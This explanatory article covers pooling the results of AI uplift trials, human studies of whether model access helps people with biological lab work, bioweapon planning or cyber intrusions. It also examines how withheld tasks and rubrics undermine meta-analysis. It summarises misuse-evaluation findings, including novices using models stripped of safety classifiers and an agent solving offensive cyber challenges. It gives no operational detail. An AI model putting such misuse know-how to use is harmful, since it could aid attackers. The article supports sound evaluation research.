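# Pooling the results of AI uplift trials when their tasks are withheld

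## Uplift trials, meta-analysis and withheld tasks

An uplift trial is an experiment that compares people who have access to an AI system with people who do not, on the same tasks. It measures uplift, the improvement in performance that access to the AI system causes, compared with access to other tools such as internet search. Researchers have run such trials in law, medicine and software engineering. In AI safety, they use them to find out whether an AI system would help somebody prepare a biological or cyber attack. Developers and governments consult the results when deciding how to release a model and with what safeguards.

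Most AI uplift trials are small, so their results are uncertain. In medicine, researchers usually address this problem with meta-analysis, a set of statistical methods for combining the results of several studies into one estimate. But evaluators often withhold an uplift trial's tasks, how hard they were and how graders scored the answers, because this information could help an attacker. A statistician combining such trials may therefore know little about what each result measures.

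### What an uplift trial compares

The participants without AI access form the control arm, and the share of them who succeed at a task is the control rate. A well-run trial assigns participants to groups at random, so any later difference between the groups, apart from luck, comes from AI access rather than from one group having more biologists. For example, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) had 153 people with almost no laboratory experience work in a laboratory. They let everyone use the internet and gave about half of them the leading language models as well. Blocks on the devices and the network kept the control arm from using AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines.

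Other control arms look different. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who run uplift trials and heard of control arms restricted to basic internet search, and of others that could consult human experts or alternative software. An uplift figure is always relative to whatever the control arm had. (The word "uplift" is also a little presumptuous, as Paskov and colleagues point out, since some trials find no improvement.)

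Someone then has to score what each participant did. Sometimes an instrument can measure the result, but graders score written plans with a rubric, which lists what earns points and how many. A score of sixty under one rubric may have nothing in common with a sixty under another.

An estimand is the exact quantity that an analyst sets out to estimate. It specifies whose performance is measured, on what task, and against what comparison. The estimand of an uplift trial is narrow. Paskov and colleagues describe each trial as estimating the effect of a specific model at one point in time, for a specific population, on a specific task. A construct is the ability or outcome that a score should capture, but the score can reflect something else. If graders mark written plans for an experiment, the construct may be the ability to carry out the experiment, while the marks mostly reflect how well people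 write plans.

The trials stay small partly because researchers cannot recruit actual attackers, and stand-ins with the relevant specialist training are scarce and expensive. The studies discussed in Paskov and colleagues' interviews, which included work outside security, had a median of 110 participants, and the smallest had fewer than 20. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, mention earlier trials with 8 to 10 participants; their own had 57. Laboratory work adds to the expense, as with Hong and colleagues, who ran 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. When a new model comes out, researchers cannot simply rerun the trial as they would an automated test, because it needs a fresh group of people.

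Rare successes also make the estimates less precise. Only nine of the 153 participants in the laboratory trial completed the main sequence of tasks, four with AI access and five without. The risk ratio (the success rate with AI access divided by the control rate) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI access cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the control rate they observed, a trial of this size had roughly a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

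Paskov and colleagues argue that no single uplift study can give a definitive answer, so policy should rest on convergent evidence from several studies with complementary designs.

### How meta-analysis averages two trials

In an invented trial A, 16 of 40 people (40%) succeed with AI access and 8 of 40 (20%) succeed without it, an uplift of 20 percentage points. In an invented trial B, 35 of 140 (25%) succeed with AI access and 28 of 140 (20%) succeed without it, an uplift of 5 points. Each estimate has a standard error, which indicates how far it would typically differ from the true uplift because of chance in who took part. The standard error is 10 points for trial A and about 5 points for trial B.

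Those four numbers are enough. A workshop by Cochrane (2018), an organisation that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, says a meta-analyst needs an estimate of the effect from each study and the variance of that estimate, which is the standard error squared. Introductory slides from Cochrane also reject two simpler methods. Combining all the participants as if they had been in one big study breaks the randomisation. If the trial with the easier task also put a larger share of its participants in the AI group, AI access would look better than it is. A simple average keeps the trials separate but gives imprecise results the same weight as precise ones.

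The standard method is inverse-variance weighting, which weights each trial by one divided by its variance. Trial A gets 1/100 and trial B gets 1/25, so trial B counts four times as much, and the pooled estimate is (1 × 20 + 4 × 5) / 5 = 8 points. A simple average would have given 12.5. The pooled estimate has a standard error of about 4.5 points, which is smaller than either trial's, and people pool trials to gain this precision. When effects are ratios instead of differences, analysts typically do the same calculation on a logarithmic scale, as Higgins, Li and Deeks (2024) explain in *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect*.

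The meaning of the 8 depends on the statistical model. The common-effect model, which many textbooks call the fixed-effect model, assumes that there is one true uplift and that trials A and B differ only by chance. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, compare this to several people measuring the height of a single wall. The random-effects model assumes that each trial has its own true effect and that the trials in hand are a sample from a larger set of possible trials. The pooled figure then estimates the average effect across that larger set. Brini and Leung compare this to measuring depression levels at different clinics, where the true values vary from place to place.

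The fixed-effect and random-effects models rest on fundamentally different assumptions. *A basic introduction to fixed-effect and random-effects models for meta-analysis* (2010) therefore warns against treating them as interchangeable, even though they use similar formulas and sometimes yield similar estimates. The random-effects model is usually more believable, but it allows for variation by assuming that the underlying effects follow a normal distribution. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, caution that its results need careful interpretation.

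The results in the example are not enough to show which model is right. The gap between the trials is 15 points, with a standard error of about 11, so two trials of the same effect would differ by at least that much almost one time in five. Two trials of quite different tasks could easily produce the same gap. Brini and Leung call the choice of model conceptual rather than just statistical, and say authors should ask themselves whether they think the studies share a common effect. Authors cannot answer that without knowing what the participants were doing.

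### Why evaluators withhold the tasks

Redaction means withholding task content, difficulty, rubrics or data from publication because they could help an attacker. The reasoning behind it goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. He distinguished several forms. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard lies in a general idea whose details a capable person could work out alone. An attention hazard can arise even when everything is already public, because an attacker faces a huge number of possible avenues and pointing out the potent ones shortens the search.

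The text of a task from a biological uplift trial may contain dangerous specifics. A rubric for a dangerous task is close to an answer key because it lists what a good answer contains. Even difficulty levels could help an attacker, since a table of which steps most people fail, and which become manageable with AI access, would show where help is worth seeking.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, applies this reasoning in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which sets out what its members think should be public. The public tier includes the research question, the general scientific domain, the profile of the participants, high-level methods and findings, and harmless example tasks. In-depth methods go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, and the Forum gives uplift studies as a case where these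 methods should stay within those networks or remain private altogether. Private datasets go to an even smaller group.

The Frontier Model Forum also lets the tier depend on the result. If an evaluation indicates that a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may choose to publish little beyond an overall risk level. This is a problem for pooling trials, because the trials with the largest effects could have the least public detail.

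Researchers also have proprietary and practical reasons to withhold tasks. Paskov and colleagues heard of proprietary constraints as well as security ones, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting data on one public question set early because a few participants had found its questions on the internet. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) doubt that hazards explain everything that is withheld. They cite a trial by the AI developer Anthropic, which set a danger threshold of five times the control arm's performance and reported that performance as 25%. The resulting threshold of 125% makes sense only if scores can exceed 100%. Anthropic published neither the rubric nor the range of possible scores, though it is hard to see how the range alone could help an attacker.

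Not every trial is redacted this heavily. Hong and colleagues describe their tasks openly, after an advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts assessed the risks of publishing. Zhang and colleagues took a middle course, reporting aggregated results without operational detail. A reviewer who collects uplift trials will therefore find that the level of documentation varies widely.

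### Three questions about a pooled result

When someone averages the results of a few uplift trials, people tend to conflate three questions: whether the numbers can be averaged, whether the average estimates a definable quantity, and whether that quantity bears on the risk of misuse.

Any set of trial results can be averaged, so a pooled estimate and its confidence interval are not evidence that the pooling made sense. The calculation for trials A and B used only their two estimates and two standard errors. It would still have given 8 points if trial A had tested troubleshooting a laboratory procedure and trial B had tested finding a flaw in software.

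It is harder to say whether the 8 estimates something definable, although one modest reading is always available. *Statistical Models for Meta-Analysis* describes a "fixed-effects" model (plural) for analysts who care only about the studies in hand and will not generalise beyond them. Under that model, the 8 is a weighted average of the two trials' effects, with four-fifths of the weight on trial B and one-fifth on trial A, whatever the tasks were. That average is well defined but hard to care about, because the weights depend on how precise each trial happened to be. Anyone who wants the 8 to mean the typical uplift on a certain sort of task has to specify which tasks count.

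Pooling ten trials of one written quiz would give a precise, well-defined estimate of uplift on the quiz, but could still provide little evidence about attacks. Ho and Berg note that uplift trials are often text-based, so they fail to capture the hands-on skill that some sceptics regard as the real bottleneck. An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues warned that finding no uplift on one pathway to harm does not rule out uplift on pathways that nobody studied. Security decisions also often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour, and an average over ordinary volunteers may be a poor guide to that behaviour.

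Reviewers in medicine read what each trial did to decide whether pooling the results would answer a meaningful question. The trials don't have to be identical. Brini and Leung think that requiring this would make meta-analysis impossible, and they would combine trials of remote care for diabetes with trials of remote care for chronic lung disease if the question is how well remote care works for chronic illness in general. A reader who disagrees with the decision to pool can say why, because the diseases and treatments are published.

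Redaction removes the information needed for that judgement. A reviewer may know that two trials both involved a "biological planning task" without knowing how much of it the control arm could do unaided or whether graders gave credit for partial plans. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees found it often unclear from model cards, the documents that developers publish about their models, whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or worked through an intensive planning exercise. Two trials with the same label may or may not share an estimand, and their published estimates and standard errors could look the same in either case.

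## The trials that might be pooled and what each one withholds

Anyone pooling uplift trials has to start from what each research team made public. The tasks in the candidate trials range from eight weeks of laboratory work to writing plans and carrying out practice attacks on computer systems. Some teams published a result for every participant, while others published little more than a single ratio.

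### Laboratory work

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues compared 77 novices who could use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with a control arm of 76. The models ran without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous biological questions. Five tasks together modelled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find the right supplies in an inventory that also listed irrelevant ones.

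The main outcome was completing all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. With AI access, 5.2% of participants did so, against 6.6% of the control arm, a risk ratio of 0.79 with a very wide interval. The clearest sign of uplift was in the cell culture task, where 68.8% succeeded with AI access and 55.3% without it. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if AI access made no difference, was 0.059, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. This was from a one-sided test, which tests only for improvement, and a two-sided test would have given a larger value.

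Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the gap in cell culture was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and the p-value fell to 0.025. But AI access may have affected who kept attending, so this comparison is less protected by random assignment. Each arm retained 64 people, which is reassuring but does not show that the same sort of people left both arms. The figure for all 153, which counts the other 25 as failures, is safer to pool.

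AI access also seems to have helped people get further even when they did not finish. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across four of the tasks, and a larger share of the AI group than of the control group completed 21 of them. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The team afterwards fitted a statistical model to the whole set of tasks and estimated a gain of 1.42 times on a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

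This one trial therefore has three risk ratios that a reviewer could use: 0.79 for the main outcome, 1.25 for cell culture, and 1.28 for cell culture among regular attenders. All three come from the same people, so they cannot enter a meta-analysis as separate trials. A reviewer who has to choose one could pick 1.28 to show uplift or 0.79 to show none. Reviewers usually guard against this by choosing the outcome before looking at the results, but they can only do that sensibly with a description of what each outcome involved.

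Hong and colleagues provide that description, which they could do because the scoring would be of little use to an attacker. To pass the cell culture task, for example, a participant had to keep more than 85% of the cells alive through three consecutive transfers to fresh containers. Keeping 70% alive through one transfer counted as a milestone. With these criteria, a reviewer can judge how demanding the task was, and another laboratory could set the same task.

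Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) disclosed even more about a much smaller laboratory trial in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government research centre, none of whom had done laboratory work before. Over about three days, each had to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT o1, a reasoning model from OpenAI. Everyone could try twice.

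On the first attempt, one of the five controls and three of the five AI users completed all three days. After the second attempt, the totals were three controls and four AI users. Finishing the third day did not guarantee that the bacteria had made the protein, and a chemical analysis confirmed it for only two controls and three AI users. The risk ratio is therefore 3.0, 1.33 or 1.5, depending on which of these counts as success. With only ten people, each of these ratios is compatible with no effect or a large one.

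Readers can work out all three because Romero-Severson and colleagues printed a table of passes and failures for each participant. The table also reveals a mistake that nobody could have caught from a summary ratio. According to the text, the second attempt added one success in the control arm, but the table shows two, and only the table's figure fits the stated total of three.

When participants in either group got stuck, an expert gave them brief guidance, so the control arm had more than the internet to rely on. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against reading too much into how well the controls did.

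They also argue against seeking statistical power in uplift studies, because people's aptitude and motivation vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. They would rather have detailed observations of how participants use AI and where they fail. If they are right, pooling has little point even when every task is public. But variation between people is an ordinary reason to run larger trials or combine small ones, and random assignment is designed to handle it. Their argument for detail is stronger, because an average cannot show which step AI access made easier, and a reviewer who does not know the step has little basis for deciding which trials belong together.

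### Questions and design problems at a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a far larger effect for work done at a computer. Their novices did eight sets of biology tasks, ranging from multiple-choice questions about laboratory troubleshooting to programming problems, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI access could use several leading models side by side. Zhang and colleagues report that AI access made novices 4.16 times "more accurate" (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

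The figure of 4.16 is almost certainly an odds ratio, although the wording suggests a ratio of accuracies. (The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing.) Zhang and colleagues label the interval as an odds-ratio interval, and they report accuracy of about 5% without AI access and a little over 17% with it. Multiplying 5% by 4.16 gives 21%, which is too high. Multiplying the odds at 5% accuracy, 0.053, by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%, which is close to the reported figure. The ratio of the two accuracies is only about 3.5, so entering 4.16 into a meta-analysis as a risk ratio would overstate the effect by roughly a fifth.

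Of the 57 participants, 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each of them typically did one of the long programming or design tasks, with or without AI access. The other ten, whose backgrounds were in subjects such as English and psychology, did all the remaining tasks, so the results for six of the eight task sets come from the same ten people. Each of the ten answered dozens of questions, alternating between having AI access and not having it.

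Alternation makes each person their own comparison, so differences in ability largely cancel out. But ten people still don't provide as much independent evidence as hundreds would. If one of the ten was unusually good at getting answers out of a language model, that person's skill affects dozens of results. The standard error has to allow for this, and a reviewer who knew only that the trial had 57 participants would not think to check whether it does.

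Results varied a great deal across task sets. On one test of virology troubleshooting, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277 with AI access. On a test about working with human pathogens, it rose from 0.104 to 0.413. Zhang and colleagues describe the second gap as larger, which is true in points, but the virology score rose by a larger factor (5.4 against 4.0).

The exception was a long virology design problem, on which the control arm scored slightly higher (0.582 against 0.534). Zhang and colleagues offer the explanation that every participant had been given the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it, and searching may be where AI access would have helped most. They also disclose that the instructions for one part left out a required section, which removed three of that part's ten marking criteria. Few readers would have guessed either fact from the scores, and without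 them a reader might have taken the result as evidence that AI access does not help with the hardest work. A reviewer could reasonably exclude the problem for these reasons.

The same level of detail helps readers interpret another headline finding, that novices with AI access beat experts on three of the four task sets with expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to an hour and a half on most of the multiple-choice sets. The comparison is still striking, but the experts had less time as well as no AI access.

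Zhang and colleagues used both public and private task sets, and participants had to agree not to share the questions. Readers get each set's format, subject, time limit and average score, along with charts of individual scores. But they cannot see most of the questions, so they cannot judge whether two sets with similar names test similar things.

### Trials by AI developers

Anthropic reports its uplift trials in system cards, its version of model cards. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, released in 2025, novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and the group with access to the model scored 2.53 times as high as the control group. Since the control group averaged 25%, the group with the model must have averaged about 63%. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as one reason Anthropic released the model under stricter safeguards.

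The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published later in 2025, reports a ratio of 1.97 on a virology task, this time with PhD-level biologists. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes a trial with 33 biologists at a similar level. Their average scores were 0.64 with the model and 0.37 with the internet alone, a ratio of 1.73. The difference was statistically significant, although graders did not judge even the best plans fully viable.

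In order of release, the ratios fall from 2.53 to 1.97 to 1.73, although the models were getting better. Differences between the trials could explain the fall. The first trial used novices and the later two used experts, who can do more without help and so leave less room for a large ratio. The tasks also changed, and the later ones may have been harder or graded more strictly. The three ratios alone cannot separate these explanations or show that newer models help people less, because they could have fallen this way even if uplift on any fixed task had doubled.

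Developers and research institutes have run trials of this kind since the early chatbots. Two from 2024 are useful as history. In the first, RAND, an American research institute, had small teams play attackers and plan a biological attack with or without a language model. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), which also introduces a trial at Amazon, summarises the RAND trial. RAND had 15 teams and used models from the summer of 2023, and the plans made with and without a model did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64). For pooling, the sample size is 15, because members of a team share one plan and cannot count as separate results.

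In the second, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students. On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was significant. These trials tested models that people now have little reason to use, which weakens the case for adding them to a pooled estimate. Anthropic's 2025 trials are better evidence of what access to a current model does.

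### Attacks on practice systems

RAND ran the main cyber trial for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and reported it in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants tried to break into computer systems set up for the trial. Only half had access to leading AI models. The challenges formed three attack chains, each a sequence of steps that participants had to complete from start to finish.

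On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI access. Aguirre and colleagues report that the uplift estimates were generally not statistically significant, and they treat the larger figure for novices as limited evidence. They are right to be cautious, because two estimates with large errors can easily differ by 13 points by chance.

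The zeros on the harder chains are also less informative than they look. If a task is so hard that everyone fails, a trial will find no uplift, whether AI access is useless or helps but not enough for anyone to succeed. Aguirre and colleagues saw the strongest effect among novices on the first questions of a chain. They interpret this as AI helping novices get started, through some mix of basic skills and motivation.

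Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI access and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though neither figure was statistically significant. These comparisons leave out everyone who failed. If AI access enabled some weaker participants to finish, the finishers in the AI group would be less skilled on average than those in the control group, and the comparison would understate how much time AI access saved. A reviewer should not pool these figures with completion rates or assume that random assignment protects them from this bias.

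RAND soon showed how quickly such a result can become outdated. Participants in the original trial had eight hours and a chatbot. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models write and run programs by themselves. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with prompts that contained no real cyber knowledge.

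This follow-up had no control arm and hardly any human contribution to measure, so it was not an uplift trial. But it means that the 18 points are the effect of giving people a 2025 chatbot. A trial that gave novices an agent the following year would test a different intervention on the same task, and pooling the two as "AI access" would average their effects as if the interventions were the same.

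In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, a smaller cyber study, 38 novices made 101 attempts across eight scenarios, and participants assisted with code got nearly one step further on average. As with Zhang's ten novices, there are more attempts than people, so treating the attempts as independent would make the result look more precise than it is. The study also measures a different kind of outcome. A gain of one step may or may not bring anyone closer to completing an attack, depending on the step.

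### What accompanies each result

The table compares what readers can find alongside the headline results of eight trials from 2025 and 2026. It draws on the main text of the research papers, the public summary of RAND's report, and the headline figures in Anthropic's system cards. "Not given" can mean that a detail was redacted or just left out, and a figure missing from RAND's summary may still appear in the full report.

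| Trial and headline result | Task content | Control result | Rubric | Score spread | Standard error | Participant-level data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues: 153 people, 5.2% against 6.6% | Public | Public | Public | Follows from counts | Follows from counts | Partly public: progress curves |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues: 10 people, 4 of 5 against 3 of 5 | Public | Public | Public | Follows from counts | Follows from counts | Public |
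| Zhang and colleagues: 57 people, odds ratio 4.16 | Partly public | Public | Partly public | Partly public: charts | Follows from interval | Partly public: charts |
| Aguirre and colleagues: 157 people, 18 and 5 points | Category only | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Gupta and colleagues: 527 people, no material uplift in biology | Partly public | Not given, only differences | Partly public | Not given | Not given, only significance | Not given |
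| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4: ratio 2.53 | Category only | Public | Withheld | Not given with the ratio | Not given with the ratio | Not given |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5: ratio 1.97 | Category only | Not given with the ratio | Not given | Not given with the ratio | Not given with the ratio | Not given |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview: 0.64 against 0.37 | Category only | Public | Not given | Not given with the scores | Not given with the scores | Not given |

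The trials differ in how much they redact. The two laboratory teams published most of what a reviewer needs, but a reviewer can do almost nothing with a ratio such as 1.97 and a one-line description of the task.

Some of the missing items have little to do with hazard. A developer might have a reason to hide a control arm's average score, since it shows roughly how hard the task is, but Anthropic published that average for Opus 4. Once the averages are public, it is hard to see a similar reason to hide how widely the scores varied. The number of novices in a trial could hardly help an attacker either.

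Pooling only the well-documented trials in the table would give an estimate based on better evidence, but about less threatening people and, in the laboratory trials, less threatening tasks. All the people in the three best-documented trials were novices, and both laboratory teams could publish their tasks because they had chosen harmless stand-ins. The trials with PhD-level biologists are among those with the most information missing. The excluded trials may have larger or smaller effects, and there is no reason to expect the same ones.

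### From published figures to a standard error

Of the eight trials in the table, only Hong's, Romero-Severson's and Zhang's report an effect and its standard error, or figures from which a reviewer can calculate both, alongside their headline results. None of the four trials run by AI developers does so.

Success counts make the calculation simple. In Hong's cell culture task, 68.8% of 77 people and 55.3% of 76 people succeeded. The variance of a success rate p in a group of n people is p(1 − p)/n, and the variance of the difference between two groups is the sum of their variances. That gives an uplift of 13.6 percentage points with a standard error of about 7.8. For the Los Alamos trial, the uplift after two attempts was 20 points with a standard error of about 28. (The formula is rough for groups of five, but no better formula would rescue that estimate.)

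The standard error can be calculated just as well from a confidence interval. For a ratio, a 95% interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction on a logarithmic scale, so its full width is 3.92 standard errors. Zhang's interval gives a standard error of (ln 6.87 − ln 2.63) / 3.92, or about 0.24. The main outcome in Hong's trial, also expressed as an odds ratio, is 0.78, and the counts of four and five successes give it a standard error of about 0.69 on the logarithmic scale.

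Under inverse-variance weighting with a common-effect model, Zhang's trial would therefore count about eight times as much as Hong's. Fifty-seven people at computers, ten of whom did most of the task sets, would outweigh 153 people who spent eight weeks in a laboratory. Hong's estimate is less precise because successes in the laboratory were rare, and the formula weights trials by precision alone, whether or not their tasks resemble an attack. A reviewer who saw only the two odds ratios and their standard errors could not tell that a computer-based trial was outweighing a laboratory one.

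For the other five trials, a reviewer can sometimes set an upper limit on the standard error but not calculate it. The Mythos Preview scores, for example, differ significantly, by 0.27. At the usual 5% level, a significant difference is at least 1.96 times its standard error, so the standard error should be no more than about 0.14. But it might be much less, and a standard error of 0.07 would give the trial four times the weight that 0.14 would, so the trial's influence on a pooled estimate remains largely unknown.

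Sperisen and colleagues describe the uplift in RAND's original trial as statistically insignificant. If that applies to the 18-point uplift for novices, the standard error is at least 18/1.96, or about 9 points. The number of novices would also give an upper limit, because a success rate varies most when it is 50%. With 39 in each arm (an invented number, for illustration), the standard error could not exceed about 11 points. In that case, disclosing the number of novices, which would be harmless, would narrow the standard error to between about 9 and 11 points, which is good enough for most purposes.

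A reviewer cannot calculate a standard error from Opus 4.5's ratio of 1.97 alone. They would need to know at least whether the ratio was statistically significant, and preferably the two average scores and the size of each group. In medicine, reviewers commonly borrow a standard error from a similar trial when a report omits it, but they have to judge which trial is similar, and that judgement depends on the missing information.

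With a complete set of standard errors, a reviewer could work out how much weight to give each trial, but still could not simply average the effects. The table mixes risk ratios, an odds ratio, differences in percentage points and ratios of average scores.

### Trials with no published result

Some trials have no published effect estimate. In 2025 Meta disclosed in the documentation for its Llama 4 models that it had run an uplift trial with novices, but it published no results or figures. Such a trial cannot be included in a pooled estimate, though its absence can still bias it.

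In medicine, trials that find no effect are the most likely to stay unpublished, so a pooled average of the published trials tends to be too high. For uplift trials, the average could be too high or too low, because a developer might not bother to write up a trial that found no uplift, or might hold back one that found a large uplift, as the Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers allow. Statistical checks for missing trials usually look for a lopsided pattern among many published results, and eight trials, only three of which have known standard errors, are far too few to show one.

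Registering trials in advance helps more. Hong and colleagues registered their trial and its main outcome beforehand, so outsiders could have learned that the trial existed and what it was meant to measure even if the result had never appeared. Developers could do the same without including dangerous details in the public entry, and a reviewer would then at least know how many results were missing.

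## Putting results on a common scale without knowing difficulty or scoring

Cochrane describes meta-analysis as a two-stage process in which the analyst first expresses every trial's effect in the same way and then takes a weighted average. The first stage is already difficult with uplift trials. Gupta and colleagues, for example, list Anthropic's 2.53× for Claude Opus 4 and Zhang's "4.16× accuracy uplift" as if they were the same kind of number, although the first is a ratio of average scores and the second is probably an odds ratio.

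The word "uplift" can refer to different kinds of numbers in different trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids it as a primary term because it doesn't specify the study design, the estimand, or the direction of the effect.

### Five effect measures

In the formulas below, p₁ is the success rate with AI access and p₀ is the control rate. The average scores with and without AI access are m₁ and m₀, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average.

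| Effect measure | Formula | What a reviewer needs from the trial report |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | Successes and participants in each group |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | Successes and participants in each group |
| Risk difference | p₁ − p₀ | Successes and participants in each group |
| Ratio of mean scores | m₁ / m₀ | Both average scores, and where the rubric's zero lies |
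| Standardised mean difference | (m₁ − m₀) / s | Both average scores and the standard deviation |

For the two measures based on scores, a reviewer also needs each group's standard deviation and size to weight the trial. In the invented trial A, where 40% succeeded with AI access and 20% without it, the risk ratio is 2, the odds ratio is 2.67 and the risk difference is 20 percentage points.

Higgins and colleagues point out that when a report gives only an effect and its uncertainty, the reviewer has to calculate the same measure for all the other trials. If one team publishes only an odds ratio, the reviewer has to convert every other team's counts to odds ratios, so the least informative report can determine the measure for the whole review.

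### Dependence on the control rate

Suppose that AI access doubles the odds of success on every task. On a task with a control rate of 5%, the odds are 5 to 95. Doubling them gives 10 to 95, a success rate of 10/105, or 9.5%. On easier tasks, the same doubling can change the success rate by a very different amount.

| Control rate | Success rate with AI access | Odds ratio | Risk ratio | Risk difference |
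|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 2 | 1.90 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 66.7% | 2 | 1.33 | 16.7 points |
| 90% | 94.7% | 2 | 1.05 | 4.7 points |

Someone who saw only the risk ratios would conclude that AI access helps a lot on the first task and hardly at all on the third, while someone who saw only the risk differences would worry most about the second. *Rank reversal in indirect comparisons* (Norton, Miller and colleagues, 2012) proves that these three measures can rank the same medical treatments in very different orders. Here, differences in task difficulty are enough to change the order.

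The ratio of rates also depends on whether a team counts successes or failures. AI access cuts the failure rate from 95% to 90.5% on the hardest task, a ratio of 0.95, and from 10% to 5.3% on the easiest, a ratio of 0.53, so the easiest task now shows the larger effect. The odds ratio only inverts, from 2 to 0.5, on all three tasks.

This does not make the odds ratio the right measure for uplift, since nobody knows whether AI access multiplies the odds by the same amount everywhere. AI access might instead turn one in ten failures into successes on every task. The ratio of failure rates would then always be 0.9, while the odds ratio would fall from about 3.2 at a control rate of 5% to about 1.1 at 90%. Two trials with different control rates can have the same risk ratio or the same odds ratio, but not both unless AI access has no effect. Choosing a measure therefore partly means guessing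 how AI access helps, and a reviewer who cannot see the tasks has little evidence for that guess.

Anyone who knows the control rate, p₀, can convert exactly between an odds ratio (OR) and a risk ratio (RR). The formulas are RR = OR / (1 − p₀ + p₀ × OR) and OR = RR × (1 − p₀) / (1 − RR × p₀). Neither works without the control rate. A published risk ratio of 1.5 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.54 and a gain of 2.5 percentage points if the control rate is 5%, but to an odds ratio of 6 and a gain of 30 percentage points if the control rate is 60%.

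Even the control rate may not be enough if a trial mixes easy and hard tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a control success rate of 5%, the other half have a rate of 90%, and AI access doubles the odds of success on every task. The overall success rate then rises from 47.5% to 52.1%, an odds ratio of only 1.20. A reviewer who saw just the totals would conclude that AI access barely helped.

If no one in the control group completes a task, calculating a ratio means dividing by zero, so analysts usually add half a success and half a failure to each group. If no one in either group completes it, as happened with one of the programming tasks in Zhang and colleagues' trial, Higgins and colleagues would leave the result out of a pooled ratio because it contains no information about the relative effect.

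A risk difference can still include that result, as a difference of zero. The result looks precise because success rates near zero have tiny variances. With 40 people in each group and the half-person correction, a task that nobody completed would get about 20 times the weight of a task that half the participants completed, and it would pull the average towards no uplift. An impossible task can therefore count heavily or not at all, depending on the measure chosen.

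### Where the rubric's zero lies

According to Anthropic, participants in its planning trials had up to two days to draft a plan, and biodefence experts graded the plans with a rubric that covered the key steps. Such a trial produces two average scores, which developers often turn into a ratio.

The ratio is the same whether the scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but it changes if the zero point moves. In the trial for Claude Mythos Preview, the averages were 0.64 and 0.37, a ratio of 1.73. Suppose every participant earned 0.20 for background knowledge that any biologist would include. A rubric without those marks would give the same work averages of 0.44 and 0.17, a ratio of 2.59, though the gap between them would still be 0.27.

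Higgins and colleagues allow reviewers to pool ratios of means from different scales only if the scales have comparable lower limits. They note that on a scale from 20 to 30, the ratio must fall between 0.67 and 1.5, however well the treatment works. A rubric for written plans that rewards clear structure or correct terminology has a similar effect, even if its scale starts at zero, because nobody scores near zero.

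The zero point of a scoring scale matters for safety decisions as well as for pooling. Anthropic's danger threshold was five times the control arm's score of 25%, which came to an apparently impossible 125%. If everyone had received 10 of those 25 points automatically, the control arm would really have scored 15. Five times that is 75, and adding back the 10 automatic points gives 85% on the original rubric, which is reachable. Whether a model could ever cross the threshold would therefore depend on points that everyone gets.

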